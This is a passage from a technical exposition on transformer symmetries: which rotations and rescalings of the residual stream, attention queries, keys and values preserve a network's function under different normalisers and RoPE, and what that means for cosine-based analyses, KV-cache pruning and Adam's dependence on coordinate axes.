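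In a model with unfolded LayerNorm, angles between raw activations are well defined only after the mean of each vector's coordinates is subtracted from that vector. For such a network, Murphy and Brostow derive the permitted matrices as M = cQ + 1aᵀ, where c is a scalar, Q is an orthogonal map that leaves the all-ones vector unchanged, and a is any vector for which M stays invertible. The second term adds a multiple of the all-ones vector, which LayerNorm subtracts again, so adding the same constant to every coordinate is also permitted. For example, the stream vectors (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2) are at a right angle. Adding 5 to every coordinate of every token's embedding turns them into (6, 4, 5) and (6, 6, 3), which are about 18 degrees apart, but the network computes the same outputs as before.

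Yukhimchuk and colleagues show how much information is in the coordinates and how much is in the quantities that rotation preserves. In their setup, a user wants to run a language model on someone else's server without revealing the text. The user embeds the tokens locally, multiplies the embeddings by a secret orthogonal matrix and sends the result to a server that holds correspondingly rotated weights. Without the rotation, comparing the received vectors with the public embedding table put the right token among the ten best guesses over 35% of the time. The rotation reduced this to at most 1.3%. They also replaced the per-coordinate gains with a single number and fine-tuned the model, which raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 0.4%. They warn that lengths, distances between vectors and repeated tokens are still visible on the server, and that stronger attacks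 could exploit these.

### Reading before or after the gain

"The input to the MLP" can mean the residual stream vector before normalisation, the vector after division by its root mean square, or the vector after the gain is also applied. With RMSNorm, the first two point in the same direction, so they have the same cosine with any other vector. The gain can change the direction, and therefore the cosine, because it scales each coordinate separately.

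Let D be a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are all nonzero. If we replace the gain g by Dg and the reading matrix W by WD⁻¹, the layer still computes the same function, but the vector passed to the reading matrix changes from g ⊙ RMSNorm(x) to D(g ⊙ RMSNorm(x)), where ⊙ is coordinate-wise multiplication. For example, the normalised vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) stay at a right angle under a gain of (1, 1), but a gain of (3, 1) turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which are about 37 degrees apart.

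Standardising each coordinate, as with ReLU neurons, does not repair this, because we can also rotate the stream before the gain acts. With a rotation Q and a gain D, the vector after the gain is DQ·RMSNorm(x), and its cosines depend on the matrix QᵀD²Q. Every symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues has this form, so a suitable rotation and gain can stretch the space by any amounts along any set of perpendicular directions. For linearly independent vectors, the angles after the gain can take any geometrically possible values, so cosines measured there are as arbitrary as in a network with no normalisation.

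The same problem affects angles between weights. The rows of a reading matrix act on the vector after the gain, so the cosine between a row and a direction in the stream means little until we fold the gain into the row. Gerstner and Schütze's cosines for gated neurons need this step. The unembedding is also a reading matrix, and Murphy and Brostow fold the final gain and the mean subtraction into each token's row before measuring angles.

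### One rotation for every layer

So far we have used the same Q at every depth because residual connections (also called skip connections) require it. Suppose the stream vector is x = (3, 4) and a layer adds z = (1, −1), so that the next layer reads (4, 3). To apply the quarter turn only from the next layer on, we would need that layer to read (−3, 4). We can rotate z to (1, 1), but no weight acts on the skip connection, so x still arrives as (3, 4) and the sum is (4, 5).

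Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) describe the same restriction from an engineering perspective in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, which extends *SliceGPT*. To choose the best coordinates for each layer separately, they have to insert a matrix into the skip connection that converts one layer's coordinates to the next layer's, which adds storage and computation.

In an ordinary pre-norm transformer, the cosine between directions at different layers is a legitimate measurement, because neither a single shared rotation nor a uniform rescaling changes it. If a direction for "French" at layer 5 has a cosine of 0.3 with one at layer 20, it still does after either transformation. In the quarter-turn example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) become (−4, 3) and (−3, 4), and their cosine stays at 0.96. The ratio of the stream's length at layer 20 to its length at layer 5 is also well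 defined.

In a compressed model with conversion matrices on its skip connections, each layer has its own coordinates, so the raw cosine between vectors from different layers is not meaningful. To compare two such vectors, we would first have to apply the intervening matrices to one of them.

A cosine can be admissible and still not measure what a researcher wants to know. A low cosine between layers 5 and 20 can't come from the choice of coordinates, so the network does use different directions at the two depths. But layers in between may read a feature from one direction and write it to another, in which case the cosine is low even though the network still represents the feature at layer 20.

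### Other normalisers

Diffusion transformers, which generate images, use normalisers that are hard to fold. Bouquet, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026) wanted to store these models' activations in 4 bits, so in *KroQuant* they tested whether a rotation would pass through six kinds of normaliser. They drew 32 random vectors with 64 coordinates and one random orthogonal matrix, normalised the vectors with and without the rotation, undid the rotation, and recorded the largest difference in any coordinate. Normalised coordinates are typically about 1 in size, so a difference near 1 is a complete failure. The table's right-hand column adds what the algebra permits with folding.

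| Normaliser | Largest deviation | Freedom that remains after folding |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 0.0000017 | All rotations |
| LayerNorm | 0.92 | All rotations, once the mean is gone |
| BatchNorm | 1.3 | Any invertible matrix, in a trained network |
| GroupNorm | 2.1 | Separate rotations within each group |
| AdaLN | 4.2 | Generally no rotation that mixes coordinates |
| AdaRMSNorm | 4.4 | Generally no rotation that mixes coordinates |

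RMSNorm commuted with rotations to within rounding error. Bouquet and colleagues attribute failures to commute to two operations tied to the axes: subtracting a mean and applying a separate gain or shift to each coordinate. They test only whether the normaliser itself commutes with a rotation, which is a stricter requirement than being able to compensate by changing the surrounding weights.

During training, BatchNorm normalises each coordinate using its mean and spread over a batch of inputs, so it fails the test for rotation symmetry. In the finished network, however, those statistics are fixed numbers. Murphy and Brostow point out that BatchNorm is then an ordinary scaling and shift that can be folded into the layer before it, so it doesn't restrict rotations, although other parts of the network, such as a ReLU, still can. GroupNorm divides the coordinates into groups and normalises each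 group separately, so a rotation can pass through it if it only mixes coordinates within the same group.

In AdaLN and AdaRMSNorm, a separate part of the network computes the gains for each input, for example from the text prompt. Because these gains are not fixed, they cannot be folded into the weights. If the gains of two coordinates vary independently, a rotation that mixes those coordinates would require a different reading matrix for every prompt.

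The position of the normaliser also matters. The original transformer and BERT are post-norm, which means they normalise the sum x + z and the result becomes the new stream. RMSNorm without a gain still commutes with rotations in this position, and the proof in *SliceGPT* uses a network that normalises after each addition. Per-coordinate gains cannot be folded into the weight matrices here, because the skip connection also carries the scaled vector and has no matrix to absorb the gain.

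Geometrically, RMSNorm puts every vector on a sphere, and the gain stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid whose principal axes are the native axes. The rotated network must also produce such an ellipsoid, since its gain also acts coordinate by coordinate. If all the gains differ in size, the only rotations and reflections that take one of these ellipsoids to another send each axis to an axis. They reorder coordinates and flip signs. A post-norm stream with ordinary gains therefore has a privileged basis that a pre-norm stream lacks. The same restriction applies to networks that normalise a layer's output, with a gain, just before adding it to the stream, as Google's Gemma 3 models do. (Normalising queries and keys, another common addition, affects only the vectors inside attention heads.)

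Dynamic Tanh replaces the normaliser with an elementwise function that multiplies the stream vector by one learned number α, applies tanh to each coordinate, and then applies a gain and a bias. As with activation functions, a matrix that mixes two coordinates does not commute with tanh, but a sign flip does, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). The whole stream can also be rescaled by c, since dividing α by c cancels the change. Murphy and Brostow give the symmetries as reorderings of the coordinates with sign flips, up to scale. A claim such as "coordinate 12 of the stream responds to French" is therefore as well defined as a claim about a tanh neuron, with the index and sign set by convention.

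Murphy and Brostow also used Dynamic Tanh to test whether normalisation explains their finding that a rotation can carry steering vectors between separately trained models nearly as well as an unrestricted linear map. They trained small image classifiers, two with LayerNorm and two with Dynamic Tanh, and exchanged steering vectors between these and 23 language models. The rotation achieved at least as large a share of the best linear map's effect with Dynamic Tanh as with LayerNorm. The share was 0.10 higher from language model to classifier and 0.03 higher, within the margin of error, in the other direction. Normalisation is therefore not necessary for the result. But the reorderings and sign flips that Dynamic Tanh allows are themselves orthogonal maps, so it also fixes the angles within each model, and Murphy and Brostow conclude that the test cannot separate this explanation from others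 that favour a rotation.

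## Queries, keys and values inside attention heads

Angles between residual stream vectors are well defined because RMSNorm allows only rotations and uniform rescalings of the stream. Most attention heads don't normalize queries or keys, and use them only in dot products between one query and one key. Stretching the queries leaves these dot products unchanged if the keys shrink to match, so a head allows many more transformations than the residual stream does.

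### Stretching the queries and shrinking the keys

Let q = W_Q x be the query at one position and k = W_K y the key at another, where x and y are the normalised stream vectors there. The head's score, also called a logit, is q·k divided by the square root of the head's dimension. For any invertible matrix Λ, we can replace W_Q by ΛW_Q and W_K by Λ⁻ᵀW_K, where Λ⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose of Λ. The new dot product is

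(Λq)·(Λ⁻ᵀk) = qᵀΛᵀΛ⁻ᵀk = qᵀk

so the attention pattern stays the same. For example, if Λ doubles the first coordinate of every query, Λ⁻ᵀ halves the first coordinate of every key. Any biases on the queries and keys transform with the same two matrices.

Zhao and colleagues accordingly list one general linear group for the queries and keys of every head. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* allows only rotations and reflections because it applies the same matrix to queries and keys. This restriction disappears if the keys can have their own matrix. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, also use only rotations, which are enough for their purpose of bringing two models' weights closer together before merging them.

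Lengths and angles both come from an inner product, a rule that assigns a number to every pair of vectors. Yao and colleagues show that no fixed inner product on keys is invariant. If Λ makes every key c times as long, the inner product of any two keys is multiplied by c², so it stays the same for every c only if it was zero. This shows that lengths aren't invariant, but angles need a further argument because uniform rescaling preserves them. A suitable Λ can send any two keys that don't lie on one line to any other two such keys, so the angle between them can take any value strictly between 0 and 180 degrees.

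If a model has no position rotations and its keys have a bias, even the origin of key space is arbitrary. Adding a vector b to every key adds q·b to all the scores of query q, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change the softmax output. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) lists such terms among the attention biases that have no effect on the output. Whether two keys lie on one line through the origin is therefore as arbitrary as the angle between them.

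Morrow also calculates the share of attention weights that these freedoms make redundant. If H heads split the model's width evenly, the share is 1/(2H), which is one in 64 for a layer with 32 heads. This small share is enough to make all the angles between one head's keys arbitrary.

### What rotary position embedding rules out

The dot product above ignores where the two tokens are. Most current language models include this information through RoPE (rotary position embedding), which groups the coordinates of a head into pairs, the rotary planes. At position t, it turns plane j of every query and key by the angle tθ_j, where the speed θ_j differs from plane to plane. If R(t) is the matrix that performs all these turns, the dot product of a query at position t with a key at position s is

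(R(t)q)·(R(s)k) = qᵀR(s − t)k

This expression depends on the positions only through their difference τ = s − t. Yao and colleagues derive which changes preserve it. Suppose the queries change by Λ and the keys by some matrix Λ′.

1. The scores stay the same for all queries and keys only if ΛᵀR(τ)Λ′ = R(τ) for every τ.
2. At τ = 0, R(τ) is the identity, so Λ′ must be Λ⁻ᵀ, as before.
3. Substituting this into the first condition gives R(τ)Λ⁻ᵀ = Λ⁻ᵀR(τ). The matrix applied to the keys must commute with every position rotation.
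4. Such a matrix cannot move anything from one plane to another. If we turn first and then move, the moved part has turned at the speed of its old plane. If we move first, it turns at the speed of its new one.
5. Within a plane, the only invertible matrices that commute with the turns are themselves turns, possibly combined with a uniform scaling. Stretching one axis changes the result of a later turn, and a reflection reverses the direction of turning.

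Each rotary plane therefore has its own angle α_j and positive scale s_j. In that plane, the keys rotate by α_j and are multiplied by s_j, while the queries rotate by the same angle and are divided by s_j. A head with 128 coordinates has 128 free numbers, compared with 16,384 without RoPE.

Step 4 requires the planes to rotate at different speeds, because planes with the same speed could mix. In practice, some speeds are very close. With the original RoPE settings and 128 coordinates, the rotation angles of the two slowest planes differ by only about one degree after 1,000 tokens. Mixing these planes in the right way nearly preserves the function on short texts, although it is not an exact symmetry.

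The remaining scales alone make angles between keys arbitrary. Suppose a head has four coordinates and two rotary planes, and we multiply the second plane of every key by 4 and divide the second plane of every query by 4. The scores at equal positions, without the division by the square root of the dimension, are as follows.

| | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| Query q | (2, 0, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 0.25, 0) |
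| Key k₁ | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Key k₂ | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 4, 0) |
| Logit q·k₁ | 2 | 2 |
| Logit q·k₂ | 3 | 3 |
| Length of k₂ | 1.41 | 4.12 |
| Cosine between k₁ and k₂ | 0.71 | 0.24 |

The two networks' logits also match at other relative positions. For example, where RoPE rotates the first plane by 60 degrees and hardly rotates the second, q·k₂ is 2 in both networks. Swapping the two planes in every query and key would also preserve the logits at equal positions, but it would change q·k₂ to 2.5 at this relative position, so the swap is not a symmetry under RoPE.

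RoPE makes it possible to say more about individual planes. The angle between two keys within one plane is invariant, because the symmetry rotates and scales both equally. Each plane's contribution to a logit is also invariant, because the query's scale cancels the key's. In the example, the second plane contributes 1 of the 3 points in q·k₂ in both networks. Without RoPE, a general Λ could redistribute those points among the coordinates. In their 2021 framework, Elhage and colleagues said queries and keys have no privileged basis. RoPE makes the planes privileged, but not the two axes inside each plane.

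The scales that training produces are not random. Bento and Seabra (2026), in *Gauge Quant*, point out that rotations leave weight decay unchanged but general invertible matrices do not, so they count only rotations as symmetries of training. *Same Function, Different Gradients* examined eight public checkpoints and found that rescaling factors between 0.837 and 1.077 would balance the sizes of their paired weight matrices. A researcher could adopt balance as a convention by rescaling each plane until its query and key weights have equal norms. Cosines between keys would then have definite values, but they would depend on the convention as well as on the function the head computes.

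### Values, and heads that share them

RoPE does not act on the values, so any invertible matrix Λ can still be applied to them. Replacing W_V by ΛW_V and W_O by W_OΛ⁻¹ changes every value from v to Λv, and the new output matrix undoes the change after the head has averaged the values. Λ need not be the matrix that acts on the queries.

We can compare values by first multiplying them by W_O. This gives the vectors that the head would add to the residual stream, where angles are well defined. For example, the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at a right angle in head space. If W_O maps them to (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), their effects on the stream are 45 degrees apart. An equivalent network can have a different angle between the two values, but their effects on the stream will still be 45 degrees apart.

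Biases complicate this slightly in models that have them on both the values and the output, such as GPT-2. The attention weights sum to one, so adding a constant vector c to every value adds W_O c to the head's output, and the output bias can be changed to subtract it. A single head's contribution to the residual stream is therefore defined only up to a constant vector. Setting the head's output to zero gives different results in the original and modified networks, because in the modified one it removes W_O c but leaves the compensating bias in place. Replacing the output with its average over many inputs avoids this problem.

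Bento and Seabra used the value-output freedom to help a model store its numbers in 4 bits. While training continued, they learned rotations of the values and of the MLP neurons that reduce outliers. They merged the value rotations into the weights, but an MLP rotation has to remain as an extra multiplication because the activation function prevents merging. At full precision, Llama-2 7B had a perplexity of 4.08 whether or not this training included the rotations, as the algebra requires.

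Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head to save memory. The query heads in a group all use the same transformed keys, so they must share one Λ. If 32 query heads share 8 key heads, a layer has 8 independent choices of Λ instead of 32. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) derives this reduction for rescalings, and *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) fits one rotation per group when aligning two models. Likewise, the group's output matrices must all undo the same change to the shared values.

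Sharing keys within a group makes some comparisons between heads possible. If one head's query is twice another's and both heads are in the same group, this holds in every equivalent network, since the same matrix multiplies both queries. The comparison is meaningless for heads in different groups, because their queries use unrelated coordinates. Even within a group, the cosine between two queries that are not parallel can change. A head's number is also only a label, like a neuron's. Zhao and colleagues count reordering the heads among the symmetries of ordinary multi-head attention.

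### Normalised queries and keys

Several current models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, normalise each query and key before taking dot products. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) gives the usual formula. The head applies RMSNorm to its query and key, with separate learned gains for each. In common implementations, all the heads in a layer share these gains. RoPE comes after this normalisation.

Without normalisation, a longer query gives larger scores, so a head can use query length to concentrate attention on fewer tokens. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) proves that normalisation makes the score independent of the magnitude of the token vectors from which the head computes its query and key, apart from the effect of the small constant in the normaliser. Learned gains cannot restore this dependence, but they do control the overall range of the scores. *Shortcut Before Circuit*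 (2026) starts all the gains at 2, so a head with 64 coordinates can initially produce scores of up to 32 after the usual division by the square root of the dimension.

It is hard to find a published account of how the gains affect the symmetry, but we can derive the effect from the RoPE result. RoPE and the dot product act on the queries and keys after the gain in the same way as before, so a function-preserving change can only rotate and scale them within each plane. The normaliser and the gain add the same restriction as in a post-norm stream, because they place the keys on an ellipsoid whose principal axes must be the native axes in every equivalent network.

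Suppose the two key gains in a plane are 2 and 1. The cross-section of the ellipsoid in that plane is an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. Turning it by 45 degrees gives a tilted ellipse that no choice of gains can produce. A half turn is always possible, and a quarter turn is possible if the gains are swapped. Continuous turns are possible only if the two gains have the same size, which makes the ellipse a circle. Queries and keys turn together, so unequal gains on either side rule out continuous turns in that plane.

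For example, suppose the query gains in a plane are (2, 1), the key gains are (1, 1), and the normalised query and key are both (1, 0) in that plane. They contribute 2 to the dot product. If we rotate both by 45 degrees before applying the gains, each becomes about (0.71, 0.71) and the contribution falls to 1.5. If the query gains are (2, 2) instead, the contribution is 2 before and after the rotation.

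The scales remain because the gains can supply them. Multiplying the key gains in the second plane by 4 and dividing the query gains there by 4 reproduces the earlier example, so cosines between keys are still arbitrary after the gain. Before the gain, a function-preserving change can only rotate or reflect the keys and multiply them all by one constant, which preserves their cosines. Angles in the residual stream are likewise well defined before the gain and arbitrary after it. A model's key cache normally stores keys after the gain.

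Some designs use a normaliser with no gain. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) applies one before RoPE to stop attention from failing at low numerical precision. Every key then has the same length. Stretching one plane would make the lengths unequal, so the only remaining symmetries are rotations within each plane, and cosines between keys are invariant. The table summarises the cases for the keys that enter the dot product. In its last row, the gains differ within each plane.

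| Design | Possible changes to the keys | Cosine between two keys |
|---|---|---|
| No position rotation | Any invertible matrix | Arbitrary |
| RoPE | A turn and a positive scale in each plane | Arbitrary |
| RoPE after normalisation without gains | A turn in each plane | Invariant |
| RoPE after normalisation with unequal gains | A positive scale and quarter turns in each plane | Arbitrary after the gain, invariant before it |

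The heads of a layer usually share their gains, so the scales in the last row are the same for all of them. Unequal gains also make the native axes of the normalised keys meaningful, up to sign changes and swaps of axes within a plane.

### KeyDiff and the angles between stored keys

A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it does not have to recompute them for each new token. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text, and several methods save memory by deleting entries. KeyDiff (Park et al., 2025) uses the cosines between keys in the same head to choose which entries to delete, on the assumption that the model can do without a key that resembles the others.

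Yao and colleagues use KeyDiff as their main example of a geometric claim at an unsuitable reading point. KeyDiff's supporting analyses report cosines, lengths and principal components of queries and keys, none of which is invariant, with or without RoPE. In the four-dimensional head, a rule that deletes one of any two keys whose cosine exceeds 0.5 would delete a key in the original network but keep both in the rescaled one. The two networks behave identically with a full cache but can behave differently once the rule has kept different tokens.

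Yao and colleagues object to the explanation of why KeyDiff works, but they do not dispute that it works. A benchmark result describes how the rule performs on one released model in the coordinates that its training produced, so the result stands even if the model could be rewritten in other coordinates. But if a head would compute the same attention whether the cosine between two of its keys was 0.71 or 0.24, the cosine alone cannot explain why one of them is redundant. Yao and colleagues argue from algebra and report no experiment that rescales a model and runs KeyDiff again, so how much performance depends on the coordinates remains an open question.

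They also derive a distance that does what the explanation needs. Let Ω be the average of qqᵀ over the queries that the head actually produces, which is called the second moment of the queries. The squared distance between two keys is then

d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ Ω (k₁ − k₂)

Multiplying this out gives the average of (q·k₁ − q·k₂)² over the queries. The distance therefore measures the root-mean-square change in the logit when one key replaces the other. If each query q becomes Λq, then Ω becomes ΛΩΛᵀ and k₁ − k₂ becomes Λ⁻ᵀ(k₁ − k₂), so Λ cancels from the distance. The same is true under RoPE, which permits only a subset of these transformations.

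If q is the only query in the example, the distance between k₁ and k₂ is |2 − 3| = 1 in both networks. If all the queries instead have zeros in the second plane, the distance is 0 and the head cannot distinguish the two keys. Their cosine is still 0.71 in one network and 0.24 in the other.

When Ω is a multiple of the identity, so that queries are equally strong in every direction on average, d is proportional to the ordinary distance between keys. If all the keys also have the same length, d and cosine similarity rank pairs of keys from most to least similar in the same order. KeyDiff's rule is therefore a reasonable approximation in a trained model to the extent that the model meets these two conditions, both of which can be measured. Neither rule uses the values, so deleting one of two tokens with interchangeable keys can still lose information carried by its value.

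### Comparing heads without head coordinates

Any quantity computed from the logits is invariant, because the logits are. To describe a head without running the model on text, we can use its weights in the combination that produces the logits. Without RoPE, this is the matrix W_QᵀW_K, which maps two stream vectors to their score. The change by Λ turns it into W_QᵀΛᵀΛ⁻ᵀW_K, which is the same matrix. With RoPE, the score also depends on the relative position τ, so the invariant object is the family of matrices W_QᵀR(τ)W_K, one for each τ.

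*Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) measures how diverse the heads of a layer are by comparing their query-key products, because comparing raw weights would give different answers for equivalent networks. With RoPE, however, the plain product describes only the scores at equal positions, so two heads could share it and still respond differently to distance. Heads can also be compared by the subspace of the residual stream that each one reads, a method Yao and colleagues credit to Yamagiwa and colleagues. Multiplying W_Q by Λ doesn't change this subspace, because it recombines the rows of W_Q without changing the space they span.

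Measures that use the query and key matrices separately can be badly misleading. *Same Function, Different Gradients* multiplied each head's query weights by its own factor c and divided its key weights by c, which leaves the model's function unchanged. It ranked the heads by gradient size before and after. In 66 tests on language classifiers, the two top-three lists shared a median of one head. The rescaling sometimes had severe effects on pruning, where engineers remove the heads that seem least important. In the most extreme of 14 pruning tests, two versions of a sentiment classifier made identical predictions until the procedure removed 22 heads from each. The two sets of removed heads differed in four heads. After pruning, one version had an accuracy of 94.84% and the other 50.92%, which is about chance for two classes.

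The paper also proves that choosing the right factors can produce any ranking of the heads, if each head can have its own factor and none of the relevant gradients is zero. Under grouped-query attention, the result applies to the groups. Balancing the query and key weights before measuring eliminated the disagreement in every test, as did measuring how removing a head changes the output.

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, asks how much we can learn about a head's function from an invariant of its weights. The invariant, ρ, measures how strongly the head's logits can depend on relative position. With G(τ) = W_QᵀR(τ)W_K, Bento sums the squared entries of G(τ) − G(0) at each distance τ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length, and divides each sum by the sum of the squared entries of G(0). ρ is the average of these ratios.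 In a head with one rotary plane and identity matrices for W_Q and W_K, the ratio is 1 when the plane has turned by 60 degrees, 2 at 90 degrees and 4 at 180 degrees. If ρ is zero, the logits don't depend on position at any of the sampled distances, whatever the input.

Bento compared ρ with a behavioural measure of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model repeat what came after it. Bento computed each head's induction score by running the models on repeated random sequences. In all four language models, heads with a lower ρ tended to have higher induction scores.

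| Model | Rank correlation between ρ and induction score | Where the ten strongest induction heads lie |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | Lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | Lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | Lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | Lowest 30% |

Bento's explanation is that induction heads match content, so their scores should depend little on where the matching token is. The correlations fit this, but a low ρ does not identify an induction head. The lowest 30% of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads contains about 307 heads. Bento considers a low ρ necessary for induction but not sufficient. Correlations in four models are weak evidence that it is necessary, particularly since ρ measures what a head's weights allow and not what the head does on real text.

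Two changes preserve the function but alter ρ. The first, which Bento acknowledges, is adding the same number to all the scores of a query. This leaves the attention pattern unchanged but can change G. Weight decay should keep the components that add this number small. The second change involves the gain of the normalisation layer before the head. Bento's definition uses W_Q and W_K without this gain, so moving part of it into the two matrices changes ρ but not the output. Folding the whole gain into them before computing ρ would fix this.

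Bento also used ρ to choose which heads to alter with YaRN, a method that changes the RoPE angles so that a model can handle longer texts but makes it somewhat worse on short ones. On 512-token texts, applying YaRN only to the half of Mistral-7B's heads with the highest ρ raised perplexity from 7.63 to 12.92, while applying it to all heads raised it to 19.37. At 4,096 tokens, perplexity rose from 5.44 to 130.34 with half the heads and to 162.96 with all of them. Both lengths are within the model's normal range, so the test does not show that the method extends it. Bento also did not alter a random half of the heads for comparison, so the smaller damage may simply come from changing fewer heads.

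## Experiments on why trained networks favour some coordinate axes

Rotating a pre-norm transformer's residual stream leaves the training loss unchanged, yet trained transformers have a few coordinates that are much larger than the others. Ashkboos and colleagues removed these outlier coordinates by rotation alone, so we need to explain why training produces weights that align large activations with the axes. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) reports that outlier coordinates emerge early in training and are particularly common in the residual stream.

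### Kurtosis as a test for favoured axes

Elhage and colleagues tested for favoured axes with a statistic called kurtosis, which doesn't require choosing a threshold for "very large". For a stream vector with coordinates x₁ to x_d and mean μ, it is

kurtosis = average of (x_i − μ)⁴ / (average of (x_i − μ)²)²

Because kurtosis uses a fourth power, a few extreme coordinates can dominate the result. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, so some papers subtract 3 and report the excess kurtosis.

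If 1,279 coordinates of a stream vector follow a standard normal distribution and one coordinate is 20, the kurtosis is about 74. A random rotation spreads the large value over all 1,280 coordinates, contributing a value of typical size 0.56 to each, and the kurtosis falls to about 3.

If the axes have no special relation to the features, each feature's direction should look random. We can draw a random direction by sampling every coordinate independently from a normal distribution and rescaling the resulting vector. An activation is a weighted sum of the feature directions, and a sum of normal variables is also normal, so in many dimensions its coordinates should have a kurtosis near 3, the value for a normal distribution. Elhage and colleagues average the kurtosis over many tokens to estimate it accurately.

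A kurtosis well above 3 is evidence of favoured axes, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule them out. If each feature lay exactly along one axis and had normally distributed values, the kurtosis would be 3 despite the alignment.

### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

Elhage and colleagues ran the first experiments on a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. They gave it 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens and counted any value with a magnitude above 6 as an outlier. A typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with at least one outlier, and the number grew with depth. The activations' kurtosis was far above 3, but it was almost exactly 3 after they applied a fixed random rotation.

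LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the outliers because its mean subtraction and per-coordinate gains both depend on the axes. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with RMSNorm and a single gain shared by all coordinates, which commutes with rotations. The model performed as well as the original, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed. The outliers can therefore form without LayerNorm's dependence on the axes.

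Another possible cause was rounding. Computers store activations with limited precision, so they lose small values when adding them to large ones. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested that a network might therefore benefit from keeping features of different sizes in different coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated the weights of the trained RMSNorm model. Its loss of about 3.02 nats (a unit of prediction error) rose on average, but by much less than the variation between random seeds. The trained model therefore didn't need its original axes to compute accurately.

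Rounding could still affect the gradients during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations. In the first, every layer read from the stream through the same rotation and wrote to it through the inverse. In the second, every read and every write had its own rotation. A learned matrix next to each rotation can compensate for it, so both models could compute the same functions as an ordinary transformer. Both reached essentially the same loss as the baseline.

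In both models, the stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. But in the model with the shared rotation, the vectors that entered the MLPs after the rotation were about as heavy-tailed as in the baseline. The outliers lay along the axes in which the layers store their weights, even though the stream sums contributions along different axes. This is strong evidence that rounding in the stream is not the cause. The model with independent rotations had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in early layers, so the large outliers seem to require many layers to share the same axes.

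After ruling out other candidate causes, Elhage and colleagues mainly suspected Adam, the standard algorithm for updating a transformer's weights, because it treats each stored weight separately. They called this conclusion provisional because they had not trained a model with a different optimiser and could not exclude a mechanism that nobody had identified.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights. If we rotate the space of weights, the gradient rotates with it, and so does the step. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) proves that every later step rotates in the same way, even when each step uses a random batch of data.

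Adam keeps two running averages for every weight: m, the average gradient, and v, the average squared gradient. Its step is

step = −η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, ε is a tiny constant, and the division applies to each weight separately. Squaring the coordinates of a vector and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating first, so the step depends on the axes.

For example, suppose two weights have the gradient (3, 4) and the learning rate is 0.1. Gradient descent moves them by (−0.3, −0.4). On Adam's first step, after the usual correction for starting its averages at zero, m/√v is (1, 1), so Adam moves them by (−0.1, −0.1). If the axes are rotated so that the first one points along the gradient, the gradient becomes (5, 0). Gradient descent then moves by (−0.5, 0), which is the same movement as before. Adam moves by (−0.1, 0), which is (−0.06, −0.08) in the original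 coordinates. This step is shorter than the one Adam took before the rotation and points in a different direction.

Adam does commute with the quarter turn used in earlier examples. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, points out that reordering coordinates commutes with squaring them and that squaring removes sign changes. Adam therefore permits the same reorderings and sign flips as a layer of tanh neurons, even where the architecture permits every rotation.

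Singh also works out which optimisers respect rotations when a model depends on two matrices only through their product, as an attention head depends on its query and key weights. A rotation Q turns the gradient G of one matrix into GQ. An update rule that uses only the current gradient respects all such rotations exactly when it has the form H(GGᵀ)G, where H(GGᵀ) is a matrix computed from GGᵀ. GGᵀ contains the dot products between the rows of G, which rotation does not change. Ordinary gradient descent has this form, and so does Muon without momentum, which writes the gradient matrix as UΣVᵀ (its singular value decomposition) and uses UVᵀ as the update. Muon with momentum also respects rotations, as does Shampoo, another matrix optimiser. RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor do not, because, like Adam, they apply coordinate-wise scaling or signs.

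One variant of Adam removes only the per-coordinate scaling. It keeps Adam's momentum and adaptive step size but uses a single scale for all coordinates, so it respects rotations. Singh compared it with eight other optimisers at recovering a hidden 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it. The four optimisers that respect rotations recovered the matrix better than the five that do not, in all three seeds. Moving gradually from Adam to the single-scale variant reduced the recovery error from 0.570 to 0.201. These results concern the solution an optimiser reaches, and Singh did not measure outlier coordinates.

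The choice of axes can change which function a transformer learns. Singh trained pairs of models that started with the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. Under gradient descent, the two models in each pair kept computing the same function to within numerical noise. Under Adam, they separated at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as a control pair that started with a tiny random difference. By the end of training, the difference between their query-key products W_QᵀW_K was 56% as large as the products themselves, so their heads no longer computed the same thing.

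### Training Adam in rotated coordinates

Maes and colleagues measured how much Adam benefits from the native axes of the weights. They computed the gradients, rotated them, computed Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotated the step back. A rotation matrix for all the weights of a modern network would be too large to store, so they approximated one by combining smaller rotations with reorderings of the coordinates.

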